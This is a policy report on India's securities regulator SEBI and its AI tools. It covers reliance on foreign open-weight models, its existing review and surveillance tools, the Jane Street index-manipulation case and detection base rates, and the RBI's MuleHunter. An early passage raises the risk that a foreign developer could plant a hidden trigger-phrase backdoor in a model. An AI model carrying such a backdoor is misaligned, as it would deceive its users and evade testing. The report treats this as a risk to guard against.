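Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. During the June shutdown, Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and the AI company Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. An Indian regulator that used a Chinese model could be replacing dependence on an ally with dependence on a rival. The danger depends on how SEBI would use the model. DeepSeek's own app sends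 prompts to the company, but the downloaded weights can run offline.

Even then, a developer could have trained the model to behave differently when it encounters a particular phrase, and testing might not reveal this. The developer could also stop publishing new versions, leaving SEBI with a working copy that gradually fell behind. American and European open-weight models reduce the risk of hidden behaviour, but their developers could also stop publishing new versions.

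All four routes need advanced chips, which India imports and which are mostly American designs. No other partner offers India as much computing power as the United States, according to *India and the United States*, published by ISAS, a research institute in Singapore. An American ban on chip sales would take effect more slowly than the June order did, because chips already in Indian data centres would normally keep working. SEBI would have time to adjust, but a large shared model would be more exposed than a small one because it would need more chips, both to serve thousands of firms and to replace those that wore out.

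## The AI tools SEBI already uses

SEBI already uses AI tools to review mutual fund advertisements, scan social media, read cybersecurity audits and help investigators prepare cases. These tools give some idea of what a domestic model could do for the regulator, although SEBI has published few results and has not named the models they use.

### Advertisements

The advertisement tool is called R(AI)DAR, short for Regulatory AI-Driven Advertisement Reviewer. It checks whether the advertisements and investor-education material of asset management companies, which run mutual funds, follow SEBI's advertising guidelines. It flags problems such as missing disclaimers and promotions disguised as education.

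A keyword search could find a missing disclaimer, but a disguised promotion is harder to catch because the reviewer has to judge the material's purpose. If a video about saving for retirement mentions only one company's funds, it may be an advertisement even if it never tells anyone to buy. A language model can make this judgement, but it may also flag honest teaching material that names a product.

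According to SEBI's annual report, R(AI)DAR is running at the Association of Mutual Funds in India, the industry body. The association's staff are therefore probably the first to see the tool's flags, but SEBI officials may also use the results, since SEBI calls R(AI)DAR an enforcement support tool. SEBI has not published how many advertisements the tool has reviewed, how many violations it has found or how often it is wrong.

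The tool covers only mutual funds so far. Stockbrokers need their exchange's approval before they publish an advertisement, according to a June 2026 consultation paper. In it, SEBI (2026) proposed a common advertising code for seven types of firm, including brokers and investment advisers. The code would replace prior approval with a "technology-enabled" framework. Advertisements would then reach investors before any official had seen them, so automated review would matter more. A shared model would help because an adviser working alone could run the same check as the regulator before publishing.

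### Social media

SEBI started Project SUDARSAN in November 2025 to find investment fraud and unregistered advice on social media. The system scans public videos, messages, images and advertisements, including those in regional languages. It checks what people say and what appears on screen for promises of guaranteed returns, false certificates and people posing as registered firms. It then gives each item a risk score and alerts SEBI, which can ask the platform to remove the post. In December 2025 the finance ministry strengthened SEBI's position by naming it an authorised agency under the Information Technology Act.

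The published figures are hard to reconcile. By SEBI's count, SUDARSAN had identified over 20,000 fraudulent items. But The Free Press Journal's *Sudarshan AI Tool Enabled SEBI To Remove 1.2 Lakh Misleading Finfluencer Posts* (2026) credits the tool in its headline with the removal of 120,000 posts. SEBI had referred about 133,000 items to the platforms by the end of February 2026, according to a government reply to Parliament reproduced in TaxGuru's *Misuse of Social Media Platform by Financial Influencers* (2026). Even if SEBI had referred every item SUDARSAN found, the tool would account for only about 15% of those referrals. The rest presumably came from complaints and manual searches by staff.

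The same reply, dated 23 March, states that SEBI was "currently not using any AI tools" to track misleading content online. The Week's *Sebi escalated 1.33 lakh manipulative contents to social media platform providers* (2026) reports the same statement, so it is not a copying error. Yet three weeks earlier Pandey had described the tool as in use, and the annual report dates its operation from November. The ministry may have relied on old information, or SEBI may have considered the system still on trial. The annual report is more detailed and was published later, so SUDARSAN was probably running, but perhaps on a smaller scale than the headlines suggested.

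No error rate is available for SUDARSAN. Anyone may discuss shares in public, but only people who give investment advice have to register. If SUDARSAN misclassifies discussion as advice, it could lead a platform to take down lawful speech.

SEBI also has a simpler check for paid advertisements that does not use AI. Platforms can look up an advertiser in SEBI's register through a direct data link and refuse anyone who is not on it. The lookup cannot hallucinate, but it does not cover ordinary posts.

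### Cyber audits and compliance reports

Firms that SEBI regulates have auditors test their systems against SEBI's Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework (CSCRF). SEBI's staff used to review the results by hand. A tool called C-SAC (Cyber-Sec Audit Compliance) now reads the audit reports, evaluates the controls they cover and gives a weighted risk score. SEBI has not published the weights, but presumably a firm with no working backups would score worse than one with an outdated policy document. SEBI's supervisors can use the scores to decide which firms to look at first.

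On 2 January 2026 Pandey said C-SAC was still under development and would identify gaps in firms' controls and classify firms by risk, according to Rediff's *Sebi AI Tool to Analyze Cyber Safety*. By the end of March it had processed reports for eight MIIs and 23 mutual funds, a small number compared with the thousands of brokers SEBI supervises. SEBI has not published how much time the tool saves or how often its scores match a human reviewer's. The tool cannot find weaknesses that the auditors missed or left out.

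Business Standard reported in November that SEBI was using AI to check compliance reports, but the technology chapter of the annual report describes no general tool for this. The newspaper may have meant C-SAC.

SEBI's system for monitoring funds remotely may also use AI. It combines data from fund companies, custodians, valuation agencies and others, and at the end of March it had 217 automatic alerts for mutual funds and 90 for portfolio managers. SEBI calls the system "algorithm-driven" rather than AI, and many of the alerts are probably fixed rules, such as a warning when a fund holds too much of one company. Brokers and clearing members also submit periodic compliance reports through a common portal, but SEBI does not mention any AI that reads them.

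### Offer documents and investors' questions

SEBI's staff also have a generative AI tool called SIGMA. They use it to process private placement memorandums, the documents in which private funds set out their terms for investors, according to Informist's *SEBI launches AI platform for investors, leverages tech to expedite cases* (2025). They also use it to search large collections of emails for "implicit approvals", presumably messages in which someone agreed to something without saying so directly. A keyword search would miss many of these. The official handling the case still has to decide whether an ambiguous message refers to the transaction.

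According to Business Today's *How Sebi chief is combating influencers with AI* (2026), Pandey said in March 2026 that SEBI was using AI to process documents for initial public offerings (IPOs), companies' first sales of shares to the public. He compared it to "an agent to help you out". It is unclear whether he meant SIGMA or a separate tool, and SEBI has not published figures on time saved. The number of newly listed companies rose from 320 to 366 in 2025-26, so saving even a little time on each document would be useful.

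SEBI had launched a public chatbot called SEVA by August 2025. It answers general questions about the securities market, SEBI's latest master circulars (which collect the rules on a subject in one place) and how to complain. Of the existing tools, SEVA is the closest to a compliance assistant for small firms, because it answers questions about SEBI's rules. Errors by a compliance assistant could be more serious, since an adviser who acts on a wrong answer may break the law, whereas an investor who gets a vague answer from SEVA can call SEBI's helpline. SEBI does not appear to have published any results on SEVA's accuracy, which would be a good guide to what a shared compliance model could achieve.

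SEBI is also piloting AI phone calls in several languages with Sarvam, a company that builds AI models for Indian languages. The calls explain to a select group of investors how to check a payment address with SEBI Check, according to The Pioneer's *Sebi launches AI-driven calling campaign to promote ‘Sebi Check’ tool*.

### Investigations and trading data

InfoMerge, an application for SEBI's investigators, combines text with trading data. It fetches a suspect's identity records from SEBI's data warehouse and looks for people connected to the suspect. It then automatically emails requests for trade details, phone records and bank statements. In 2025-26 SEBI added functions that search the identity records and trade logs for suspicious patterns, draw a diagram of the connections and produce an AI-written summary. InfoMerge can also prepare summonses and the internal note for appointing an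 investigating officer.

SEBI uses InfoMerge to investigate insider trading and fraudulent or unfair trade practices. SEBI says the system has cut processing time "considerably" but gives no figure. It took up 402 investigations of all kinds in 2025-26 and completed 338, but these totals don't measure how much the software contributed.

Only part of this work needs a language model. Ordinary software can find two traders who share a phone number or address, and gives the same answer every time. A language model can turn the results into a readable summary, but it might include a connection that is not in the records, so an investigator would have to check each connection before SEBI summoned anyone because of it.

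SEBI has disclosed much less about AI in trading surveillance. The exchanges watch trading in real time, and SEBI has its own system covering shares, share derivatives and commodity derivatives. In SEBI's *Chairman's Statement*, Pandey writes that AI and machine-learning models help detect complex manipulation and frauds involving networks of people. He does not describe the models or say how many alerts they produce or how many of those lead to a case.

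When a reporter asked in February 2026 about AI for detecting insider trading in real time, Pandey talked about influencers, advertisements and cyber audits instead, according to The Tribune's *Using AI for real-time tracking of financial influencers giving illegal investment advice*. SEBI's use of AI on trading data may be less advanced than its use in those areas. Pandey may also have withheld details deliberately, since traders who knew what triggered an alert could avoid it.

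When SEBI published its annual report, it was planning a platform to visualise market surveillance data in 2026-27. It also planned to automate parts of its investigations into corporate fraud and front-running, in which someone trades ahead of a large order they know is coming.

A language model is poorly suited to searching trading records directly. The records are mostly numbers and codes, and a suspicious order usually looks normal until software compares it with thousands of others. Statistical methods make these comparisons faster and with less computing power. Network analysis, which maps links between accounts, can find groups of traders acting together. A language model could still help by writing search code or explaining an alert to an official.

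### Who built the tools

SEBI says it developed SIGMA, InfoMerge and C-SAC itself, and press coverage describes SUDARSAN as an in-house tool. SEBI does not name the builder of R(AI)DAR. Sarvam appears to be the only outside AI company it has publicly named as a partner in its current tools. SEBI had earlier shortlisted four firms, including ESF Labs and Pelorus Technologies, to supply a "web intelligence tool" for monitoring social media, according to The Free Press Journal's *SEBI to monitor social media using AI, shortlists tech firms*. No public evidence shows that any of them worked on SUDARSAN.

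SUDARSAN is an in-house tool, but its developers probably combined models built by others with their own software. The tool has to recognise speech in several languages and interpret images, and SEBI is unlikely to have trained models for all of that from scratch. SEBI has not disclosed whether those models are open-weight or hosted, or whether they are Indian or foreign.

SEBI has built a set of "wrapper APIs" for its developers. An API is an interface that lets one program use another's functions. These sit between SEBI's applications and the AI models, so an application can send text, an image or a video without connecting to a particular model. SEBI does not name the models behind the wrapper. If they run on its own servers, it has already dealt with much of the confidentiality problem Pandey raised in October. If they are hosted abroad, some of its supervisory data may already be leaving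 the country. For 2026-27 SEBI plans to run generative AI both on its own premises and in the cloud, so where the models run may differ from one tool to another.

The wrapper should also make it easier to change models. SEBI could send the same advertisements to its current model and a domestic one, compare their answers with those of human reviewers, and switch only if the domestic model did well enough. The test would cost little and could begin with an adapted open-weight model.

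SEBI was already discussing its dependence on suppliers before it announced the proposed model. In September, Pandey joined a panel at the Global Fintech Fest that covered "critical technology dependencies", according to TaxGuru.

### Tasks for a common model

A shared language model could take over much of the reading that SEBI's current tools do, and some of the work SEBI plans to automate next.

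| Task | Present tool and status | Main material | Likely role for a common language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing fund advertisements | R(AI)DAR, running | Advertisements and educational material | Most of the review |
| Scanning social media | SUDARSAN, probably running | Speech, video, images and text | Judging the text, alongside speech and image models |
| Reading cyber audits | C-SAC, running on a small scale | Audit reports | Finding gaps, with fixed rules for the score |
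| Processing offer documents | SIGMA for private funds, running; IPO tool not named | Long legal documents | Finding omissions and drafting questions |
| Answering investors | SEVA, launched | Circulars and guidance | Most answers, with links to the rules |
| Sorting complaints | Planned | Investors' complaints | Sorting and spotting new problems |
| Preparing investigations | InfoMerge, running | Identity, trade, phone and bank records | Summaries and draft letters |
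| Watching the market | Machine-learning models, no details published | Orders and trades | Explaining alerts |

Some tasks suit a language model but involve data too sensitive for a service that SEBI shares with firms. A cyber audit report may describe an exchange's vulnerabilities, and a complaint may contain an investor's account details. SEBI received 61,788 complaints through its main portal in 2025-26, enough to justify sorting them automatically, but it would need to process them on a separate copy of the model or remove the personal details first.

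SEBI also plans an internal platform that would let staff without technical training question its data in plain language. If an official wanted to know which brokers' complaints had doubled since last year, a language model could translate the question into a database query and ordinary software could do the counting. The official could inspect the query if the result looked odd. The same arrangement would work for trading records without the model having to read the trades.

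## The Jane Street case and the detection of manipulation

In July 2025 SEBI accused Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares. Jane Street denies it, and no tribunal has yet ruled. SEBI set out its evidence in a 105-page interim order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The order contains enough trading data to judge which parts of such a case software could find and which depend on human investigators.

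### Index options on expiry day

The Bank Nifty index tracks the shares of 12 Indian banks. Traders can bet on it with options, which expire on a fixed day. A call option pays out if the index ends that day above a chosen level, called the strike, and a put option pays out if it ends below. For example, a put with a strike of 47,000 pays 900 rupees per unit if the index closes at 46,100. The buyer pays the seller a price for the option. On expiry day that price can be tiny compared with the possible gain, which attracts many small traders.

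On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times the turnover in the shares of the index's 12 banks. This comparison uses the options' cash equivalent, which is the value of shares that would gain or lose as much from a small move in the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the index's top banks. SEBI's theory depends on this imbalance. A firm with enough money to move the share prices would also move the index, and so change prices in a far larger market where most traders accept the index level as it is.

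### The trades of 17 January 2024

SEBI examined this day most closely because it was Jane Street's most profitable in Bank Nifty options. HDFC Bank had announced disappointing results the evening before, and the index opened at 46,574, about 3% below its previous close. The table shows Jane Street's trades in the banks' shares and futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) and its bets against the index.

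| Time | Banks' shares and futures | Bets against the index through options, in cash equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 9:22 | Bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth in six large banks | Grew by 87.5 billion rupees |
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth in all | Grew by 321 billion rupees |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth | Peaked at 466 billion rupees around 13:53 |

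In the first eight minutes the index rose about 600 points to 47,177. Over the morning, Jane Street was by far the largest net buyer of the banks' shares and futures, and it accounted for 15 to 25% of all trading in most of them. In the afternoon it sold practically everything it had bought, and more, and the index closed at 46,064.

Jane Street had bought puts and sold calls, so it gained as the index fell. At 9:22 a put with a strike of 47,000 cost about 122 rupees and a call with the same strike about 308. By 15:29 the put was worth 936 rupees and the call less than one. Jane Street made 7.35 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day and lost 616 million on its trades in shares and futures, a net gain of about 6.7 billion.

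### SEBI's argument

SEBI argued that nobody would buy and sell so much within a day, at a loss, unless the purpose was to move the index. It said Jane Street held the index up in the morning to sell calls at inflated prices and buy puts cheaply, then pushed the index down before the options expired. SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. Over the 15 days, Jane Street made 39.1 billion rupees on the options and lost 2 billion on the shares and futures.

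SEBI alleged that Jane Street used a simpler strategy, which the regulator called "extended marking the close", on six more days. On 10 July 2024, for example, the firm sold about 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures in the last hour, when its bets against the index reached 442 billion rupees. The last three of these days were in May 2025 and involved the broader Nifty index. The exchange had warned the firm about such trading that February. SEBI put the unlawful gains over all 21 days at 48.4 billion rupees. It did not deduct the losses on shares and futures, which it regarded as a cost of the scheme.

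SEBI compared the price of each trade with the price of the trade just before it and added up the differences to show that Jane Street's trades were aggressive. ICICI Bank's shares fell by 6.45 rupees during the morning's buying. Jane Street's purchases added up to a rise of 1,653 rupees, and everyone else's trades to a fall of 1,659.

These totals cannot represent how far Jane Street moved the price, because the share cost only about 990 rupees. Much of each total probably comes from trades alternating between the price buyers offer and the slightly higher price sellers ask. Each time Jane Street buys at the higher price and someone else's trade then takes place at the lower one, the method counts a rise for Jane Street and a fall for the others. The totals do show that Jane Street was an impatient buyer, but impatience is also normal for a trader who wants to close a price gap before a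 competitor does.

The trade sizes in the table are stronger evidence. In the morning, Jane Street's new bets against the index were 7.3 times as large as its purchases of shares and futures. Moving the index slightly could therefore earn the firm many times what it cost.

SEBI ranked Jane Street's trading days by profit in Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, and kept the 19 that were expiry days. Officials then studied the trades minute by minute, partly using graphs, kept 17 of those days, and added one from an earlier review. This method would have missed any days when Jane Street traded the same way but lost money, and such days might make the strategy look more like a risky bet. SEBI wrote that profit alone was not a sign of illegality and that the firm's other trading days still had to be investigated.

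### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street described its trading as "basic index arbitrage" in a letter to its staff, according to the Business Standard journalists Tiwari and Modak. In index arbitrage, a trader buys an index in the market where it is cheaper and sells it in another where it is more expensive. The trader profits when the two prices meet, whichever way the market as a whole moves.

There was a large gap of this kind on 17 January. When trading began, options implied a Bank Nifty level more than 500 points above that of the underlying shares, according to *More than arb*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

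The prices in SEBI's order confirm this. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike amounts to agreeing to buy the index at that strike, so the implied index is the strike plus the call price minus the put price. At the end of the first minute, the options with a strike of 47,000 implied an index of 47,000 + 480 − 145 = 47,335, while the actual index stood at 46,814. By 9:22 the implied index had fallen to 47,186 and the actual one had risen to 47,177. The gap shrank from 521 points to about 9 as the shares rose and the options fell, as they would if traders were buying the shares and selling the options.

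The price of the call with a strike of 47,000 fell between the end of the first minute and 9:22, although the index rose. This is a good defence of Jane Street's trading in the first eight minutes, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the firm's share purchases were inflating call prices at that point.

The arbitrage defence is weaker for the rest of the day. Jane Street kept buying for more than two hours after the gap had almost closed. New gaps may have opened, but an arbitrageur would normally hold roughly equal amounts on the two sides and buy the shares roughly in proportion to their weight in the index. HDFC Bank, India's largest bank by market value, made up only about 7% of Jane Street's purchases that morning.

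A source told Risk.net that Jane Street was running parallel strategies. If one strategy was closing the gap while another was betting on a fall after HDFC Bank's results, that could innocently explain both the unequal sides and the small purchases of HDFC Bank. Betting on a fall is lawful, so SEBI would then need to show that Jane Street bought the shares to improve the terms of its bet.

In August 2024 Jane Street told SEBI that the trades served to "remove unwanted delta", meaning exposure to moves in the index. SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement. The morning's purchases did reduce that exposure, but they offset only about a seventh of the new bets.

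The firm also disputes that it moved prices. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), the firm's lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal (SAT), which hears appeals against SEBI, that the banks' shares had risen when Jane Street sold. That would weaken SEBI's case for those periods, though the shares might have risen further without the selling.

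SEBI's own evidence may be the most awkward for its case. In its appeal, Jane Street claimed that SEBI's surveillance department had examined its trades and, in over 90% of the periods studied, could not establish that the firm had moved prices to its advantage, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*. Jane Street also said that an NSE report found no evidence of manipulation in 48 of 53 time slots, according to Angel One's *Jane Street Moves SAT Seeking Access to SEBI, NSE Reports*. The two figures may come from the same count, since 48 out of 53 is 90.6%. The firm accuses SEBI of telling the exchange to abandon "objective criteria" for a method that would produce a finding of manipulation.

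*Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that the two reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 17 January and 11 of the other days in SEBI's order. But *Sebi vs Jane Street* (Outlook Business) reports that the exchange had looked only at a handful of stocks in the first hour of trading. If so, it examined the part of the day that arbitrage explains best and missed the afternoon's selling. The exchange's failure to establish manipulation in 48 of 53 slots also does not rule it out, and the exchange may have found something in the other five.

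### The proceedings

SEBI's order barred four Jane Street companies from the market until they deposited the 48.4 billion rupees. They did so within weeks, and SEBI lifted the ban on 21 July 2025, but it told the exchanges to keep monitoring the firm closely. Deccan Chronicle reported that Jane Street had not resumed trading in India as of October 2026.

The appeal, filed in September 2025, has so far focused on access to documents. Jane Street wants the earlier surveillance reports, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and a complaint that a hedge fund manager in the United Arab Emirates made before SEBI set up a new team in December 2024. According to Business Standard, SEBI told the tribunal that it had already supplied the exchange's report and 10 gigabytes of data, and that much of the rest was confidential, irrelevant or premature.

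In October 2026 Jane Street asked for order logs that identify the traders on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that their identities were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion, and that its investigation was continuing. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). It appears not to have ruled by early December. The decision will settle which records the firm may see, but not whether it manipulated the market.

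### What surveillance software could have caught

Exchanges and regulators usually start with fixed rules. Software might raise an alert when one trader accounts for more than 15% of the day's trading in a stock, or cancels an unusual number of orders. A rule that flagged any trader with a large share of the trading in several bank stocks and a much larger opposite position in index options would have caught Jane Street on 17 January. The first condition alone would also have caught honest arbitrageurs, but the second would have excluded those whose stock and options positions matched in size.

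Traders can adapt to fixed rules once they know or guess them. The exchange's February 2025 warning mentioned using share trades to favour large options positions. On 15 May, Jane Street bought heavily in futures but did not trade the shares. SEBI inferred that the firm wanted to appear to comply. Whatever the firm's reason, a rule covering only share trades would not have flagged the futures purchases.

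Anomaly detection software learns from past data what is normal for a trader or a market and gives a high score to whatever departs from it, so it does not need a rule for each kind of manipulation. Jane Street traded about 107 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures on 17 January, five times as much as the day before and four times as much as the day after, which would almost certainly have stood out. But expiry days are unusual for every firm that trades options. If the software compares each expiry only with earlier ones, a manipulative pattern that a firm repeats will gradually count as normal. SEBI found the main pattern in Jane Street's trading on 15 days within about ten months.

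Developers can also train a machine-learning model on known cases of manipulation, but these are rare and each takes years to confirm. SEBI's order has detailed data on 21 days of trading that developers could use as examples, but the manipulation is still only alleged. A model trained on those days would learn SEBI's disputed definition of manipulation. If the order were later overturned on appeal, the model would keep flagging the same conduct until someone retrained it.

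Some schemes can be detected only through network analysis, which links accounts that share an address, phone number, owner or bank account. Linking Jane Street's companies was easy. SEBI first identified them from the janestreet.com domain they gave when they opened their accounts, and found more links in audited accounts. Foreign portfolio investors may not buy and sell the same shares within a day, so an Indian company in the group did the intraday share trading, while companies in Singapore and Hong Kong made most of the group's options profits. A system that analysed each company separately would have detected only part of the strategy.

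In other cases, the main discovery may be that the traders are linked. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian entities of distorting futures prices with alternating trades to profit on options in smaller, less liquid stocks, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). Each entity's trades might look ordinary on their own. Network analysis would link the two, but many families and company groups also share an address and trade legally.

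SEBI's own chronology of the Jane Street case begins with press reports in April 2024. Jane Street had sued the hedge fund Millennium in the United States over an allegedly stolen trading strategy, and reports of a hearing revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. SEBI then began to examine Jane Street's trades. By the end of that month, 12 of the 21 days had passed. The exchange may have had earlier alerts that it did not pursue, but SEBI describes no step before the press reports.

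After that, SEBI knew whose trades to examine. Ranking one firm's days by profit is simple, but searching the whole market for an unknown manipulator is much harder because almost all trading is honest.

### A base-rate example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose software examines 1,000,000 account-days, each being one account's trading on one day, and 100 of them are manipulative. The software catches 95% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

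A detector that caught 95 of the 100 manipulative account-days in a million, and wrongly flagged 1% of the 999,900 honest ones (9,999), would send investigators 10,094 alerts. Only 0.9% of those would be real. Checking each alert for an hour would keep five or six people busy for a year. One busy expiry day in India probably produces more than a million account-days, since 1.6 million traders were active in Bank Nifty options on 17 January. In all of 2025-26, SEBI completed only a few hundred investigations.

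Overall accuracy would hide this problem. The detector in the example correctly classifies 99% of account-days, but a program that never raised an alert would correctly classify 99.99%. A regulator choosing a detector should measure what share of its alerts identify real manipulation, using data in which manipulation is as rare as in the actual market.

Catching all 100 real cases would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would leave about 1,000 false alarms and raise the share to almost 9%.

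Running a second check on the alerts could help even more. If it also caught 95% of real cases and wrongly flagged only 1% of the false alarms, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. These figures hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But if the first check flags an arbitrageur for holding large opposite positions on expiry day, the second probably will too.

### Intent and the use of a language model

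A regulator could not fairly freeze an account because of an alert that is wrong 99 times out of 100, so investigators have to find out why the person traded. One of the regulations SEBI cites against Jane Street covers "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading. Another covers manipulating a benchmark price and does not use that word, but SEBI still argues at length that Jane Street planned the trades, because its case depends on distinguishing them from hedging or arbitrage. The same purchase at 9:20 could be aggressive arbitrage or manipulation, and ECGI's *Expiry Day and the Governance of Algorithmic Trading* describes the case as blurring the line between the two.

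Evidence of purpose is mostly text, such as messages between traders, descriptions of strategies, instructions to programmers and explanations to the regulator. A message proposing to buy bank shares until the options were in place would be stronger evidence than any price analysis. A record made before the trades that set out separate arbitrage and bearish strategies, each with its own limits, would help the defence. A language model could search thousands of such documents for relevant passages, much as SEBI's existing tools search emails for implicit approvals. It could also monitor foreign court filings and news for mentions of Indian markets like those that led to this case.

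A language model could also help investigators test a defence. An official could ask it to write code that calculates the index level implied by options, minute by minute, for all 18 Bank Nifty days. Jane Street's defence would look stronger if the firm bought shares mainly when there was a gap between that level and the actual index, while SEBI's case would look stronger if the firm kept buying when there was no gap.

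The model could also compare the exchange's report with SEBI's order and list where they used different hours, shares or tests. This would help explain why the two teams apparently reached different conclusions from overlapping data. However, a hallucinated time or amount in an order that freezes billions of rupees would give the defence an easy way to challenge it.

Using a model would also add to the records a defendant might demand. Jane Street is already asking for reports that SEBI did not rely on. A firm accused with the help of a language model could ask for the prompts, the discarded drafts and any answer that described its trades as innocent. SEBI would have to store these records securely and be able to show which version of the model produced them, even if it had replaced the model before the tribunal heard the case.

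## Shared AI systems for financial firms in India and South Korea

Another Indian regulator, the RBI, already supplies AI to firms it supervises. Its innovation arm gives banks MuleHunter.AI, a tool that looks for accounts criminals use to move stolen money. In August 2025, more than a year before Pandey's speech, an RBI committee recommended home-grown AI models for the whole financial sector. South Korea chose a cheaper option, a platform where financial firms can find and test existing models. These are the closest precedents for an AI model run as DPI, although none is a language model that thousands of small firms use every day.

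### MuleHunter.AI

Criminals who steal money online usually move it quickly through several layers of bank accounts, which makes it hard to recover. The accounts often belong to "mules", people who expected easy money or acted under pressure. Banks used fixed rules to look for mules, such as flagging any new account that received more than a certain sum. The RBI's wholly owned Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH) consulted banks and found that such rules were slow and raised many false alarms, according to RBIH's *MuleHunter.ai*.

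RBIH announced MuleHunter in December 2024. The tool uses machine learning on transactions and account details to score how likely each account is to be a mule, according to the RBI's *Annual Report* (2026). MediaNama (2025) reports that RBIH developed it by studying 19 behaviours typical of mules. Suvendu Pati, a chief general manager at the RBI, put the number of patterns at 90 in August 2025, according to Asia Insurance Post's *15 more banks to implement RBI’s MuleHunter in next 2 months* (2025). The figure of 19 may date from the launch. One of the patterns is that most mule transactions take place between 11 pm and 1 am, when many bank call centres are shut and victims cannot get help. The tool also tracks devices, internet addresses and fake identity documents, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

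A student's account that normally receives a few thousand rupees a month should get a high score if six strangers pay in 400,000 rupees one night and the account is empty again 20 minutes later. But an account might look much the same if relatives paid in money for a wedding and the family then used it to pay the caterer. The RBI leaves the next step to the bank, which is supposed to investigate the account before acting.

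MuleHunter appears to run inside each bank. Pati said banks have to provide the infrastructure and data scientists, which would make little sense if RBIH ran the tool centrally. He also said the tool would improve as more banks joined, because it would learn from more fraud. Public descriptions do not explain how what the tool learns at one bank is shared with the others. Banks might send RBIH examples of confirmed mules, or only statistics about them. Brokers would want to know what information they would have to share before they agreed to contribute to a SEBI model.

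Six banks were using MuleHunter at the start of August 2025, and Pati expected at least 15 more within two months. Twenty-three banks were using it on 10 December and 26 on 31 March 2026, when four more were installing it. In April 2026 M. Nagaraju, the head of the finance ministry's financial services department, was still urging banks to adopt it, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026). Adoption therefore seems to be voluntary, and slower than the RBI had hoped even though the tool is free.

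#### Results

The RBI has published very little about how well MuleHunter works. In November 2025 its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said the tool was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month'* (2025). But when MediaNama filed a request under India's right-to-information law for the number of accounts, the RBI refused, saying that it held the data in trust for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests.

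Deccan Herald's *Banks to use AI based system to detect 'mule' accounts* (2025) reported that an RBI pilot had identified and blocked 1.3 million mule accounts at one state-owned bank, which is hard to reconcile with the governor's figure. At 20,000 a month, all the participating banks together would need more than five years to reach that number. The newspaper may have counted every account the system flagged, or its figure may be wrong.

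Pati said that 90% of MuleHunter's alerts were correct, whereas 80% of the alerts from other platforms were false. If so, MuleHunter has largely solved the base-rate problem that makes market manipulation hard to detect. That would be remarkable given how rare mules are. Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection*, which describes a project with a large private bank, puts true cases at under 0.0035%, or 35 in a million. At that rate, a tool that found 28 of the 35 mules in a million accounts could raise only about three false alarms for 90% of its alerts to be correct. MuleHunter may be flagging only the most obvious cases, or mules may be more common at the banks that use it. Only six banks had the tool when Pati spoke, and he did not say what share of mules it misses.

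If the tool raises 20,000 alerts a month and 90% are correct, it still flags about 2,000 innocent customers.

#### Payment, control and responsibility

Pati said that MuleHunter was free to banks "for now", so the RBI pays for development and may charge later. A small bank would still struggle to find data scientists. The benefit to small banks is unproven, because the first five users were AU Small Finance Bank and four large state-owned banks, and the RBI has not published a full list.

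RBIH controls MuleHunter, and its owner, the RBI, also supervises the banks that use the tool. The RBI told MediaNama that it held no details of any guidelines or advisories sent to banks about MuleHunter. Each bank decides what to do about an alert, so the bank is probably accountable to any customer it wrongly flags.

The RBI has since written rules for suspect accounts in general. Under a draft from September 2026, a bank could immediately stop suspect money from leaving an account, and the customer would have 20 days to explain the transaction, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). The RBI issued the final rules on 27 November with some changes, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). They cover six categories of banks, including small finance banks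 and urban co-operatives. They take effect on 1 July 2027, about two years after MuleHunter began scoring customers, though a bank may adopt the procedure earlier. Until then, there is no uniform procedure for customers MuleHunter wrongly flags.

#### The shared fraud registry

RBIH is also building a registry of suspicious and fraudulent transactions that banks report, as part of its Digital Payment Intelligence Platform. Seven banks had joined the pilot by the end of March 2026. *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) reports that a bank opening a new account can check whether the customer's name appears in the mule data and, if it does, investigate further. In a second phase, RBIH plans an AI model that would give banks a risk score for each payment in real time.

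A shared registry makes it harder for a mule to move to another bank after being caught. But one bank's mistake can also affect an innocent customer at every other bank that uses the registry. The RBI plans to explore linking the registry to MuleHunter in 2026-27. If MuleHunter's false alarms entered the registry unchecked and the tool was then trained on that data, it could learn to repeat its mistakes. Banks could prevent this by reporting only cases that an investigator has confirmed.

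### The FREE-AI report

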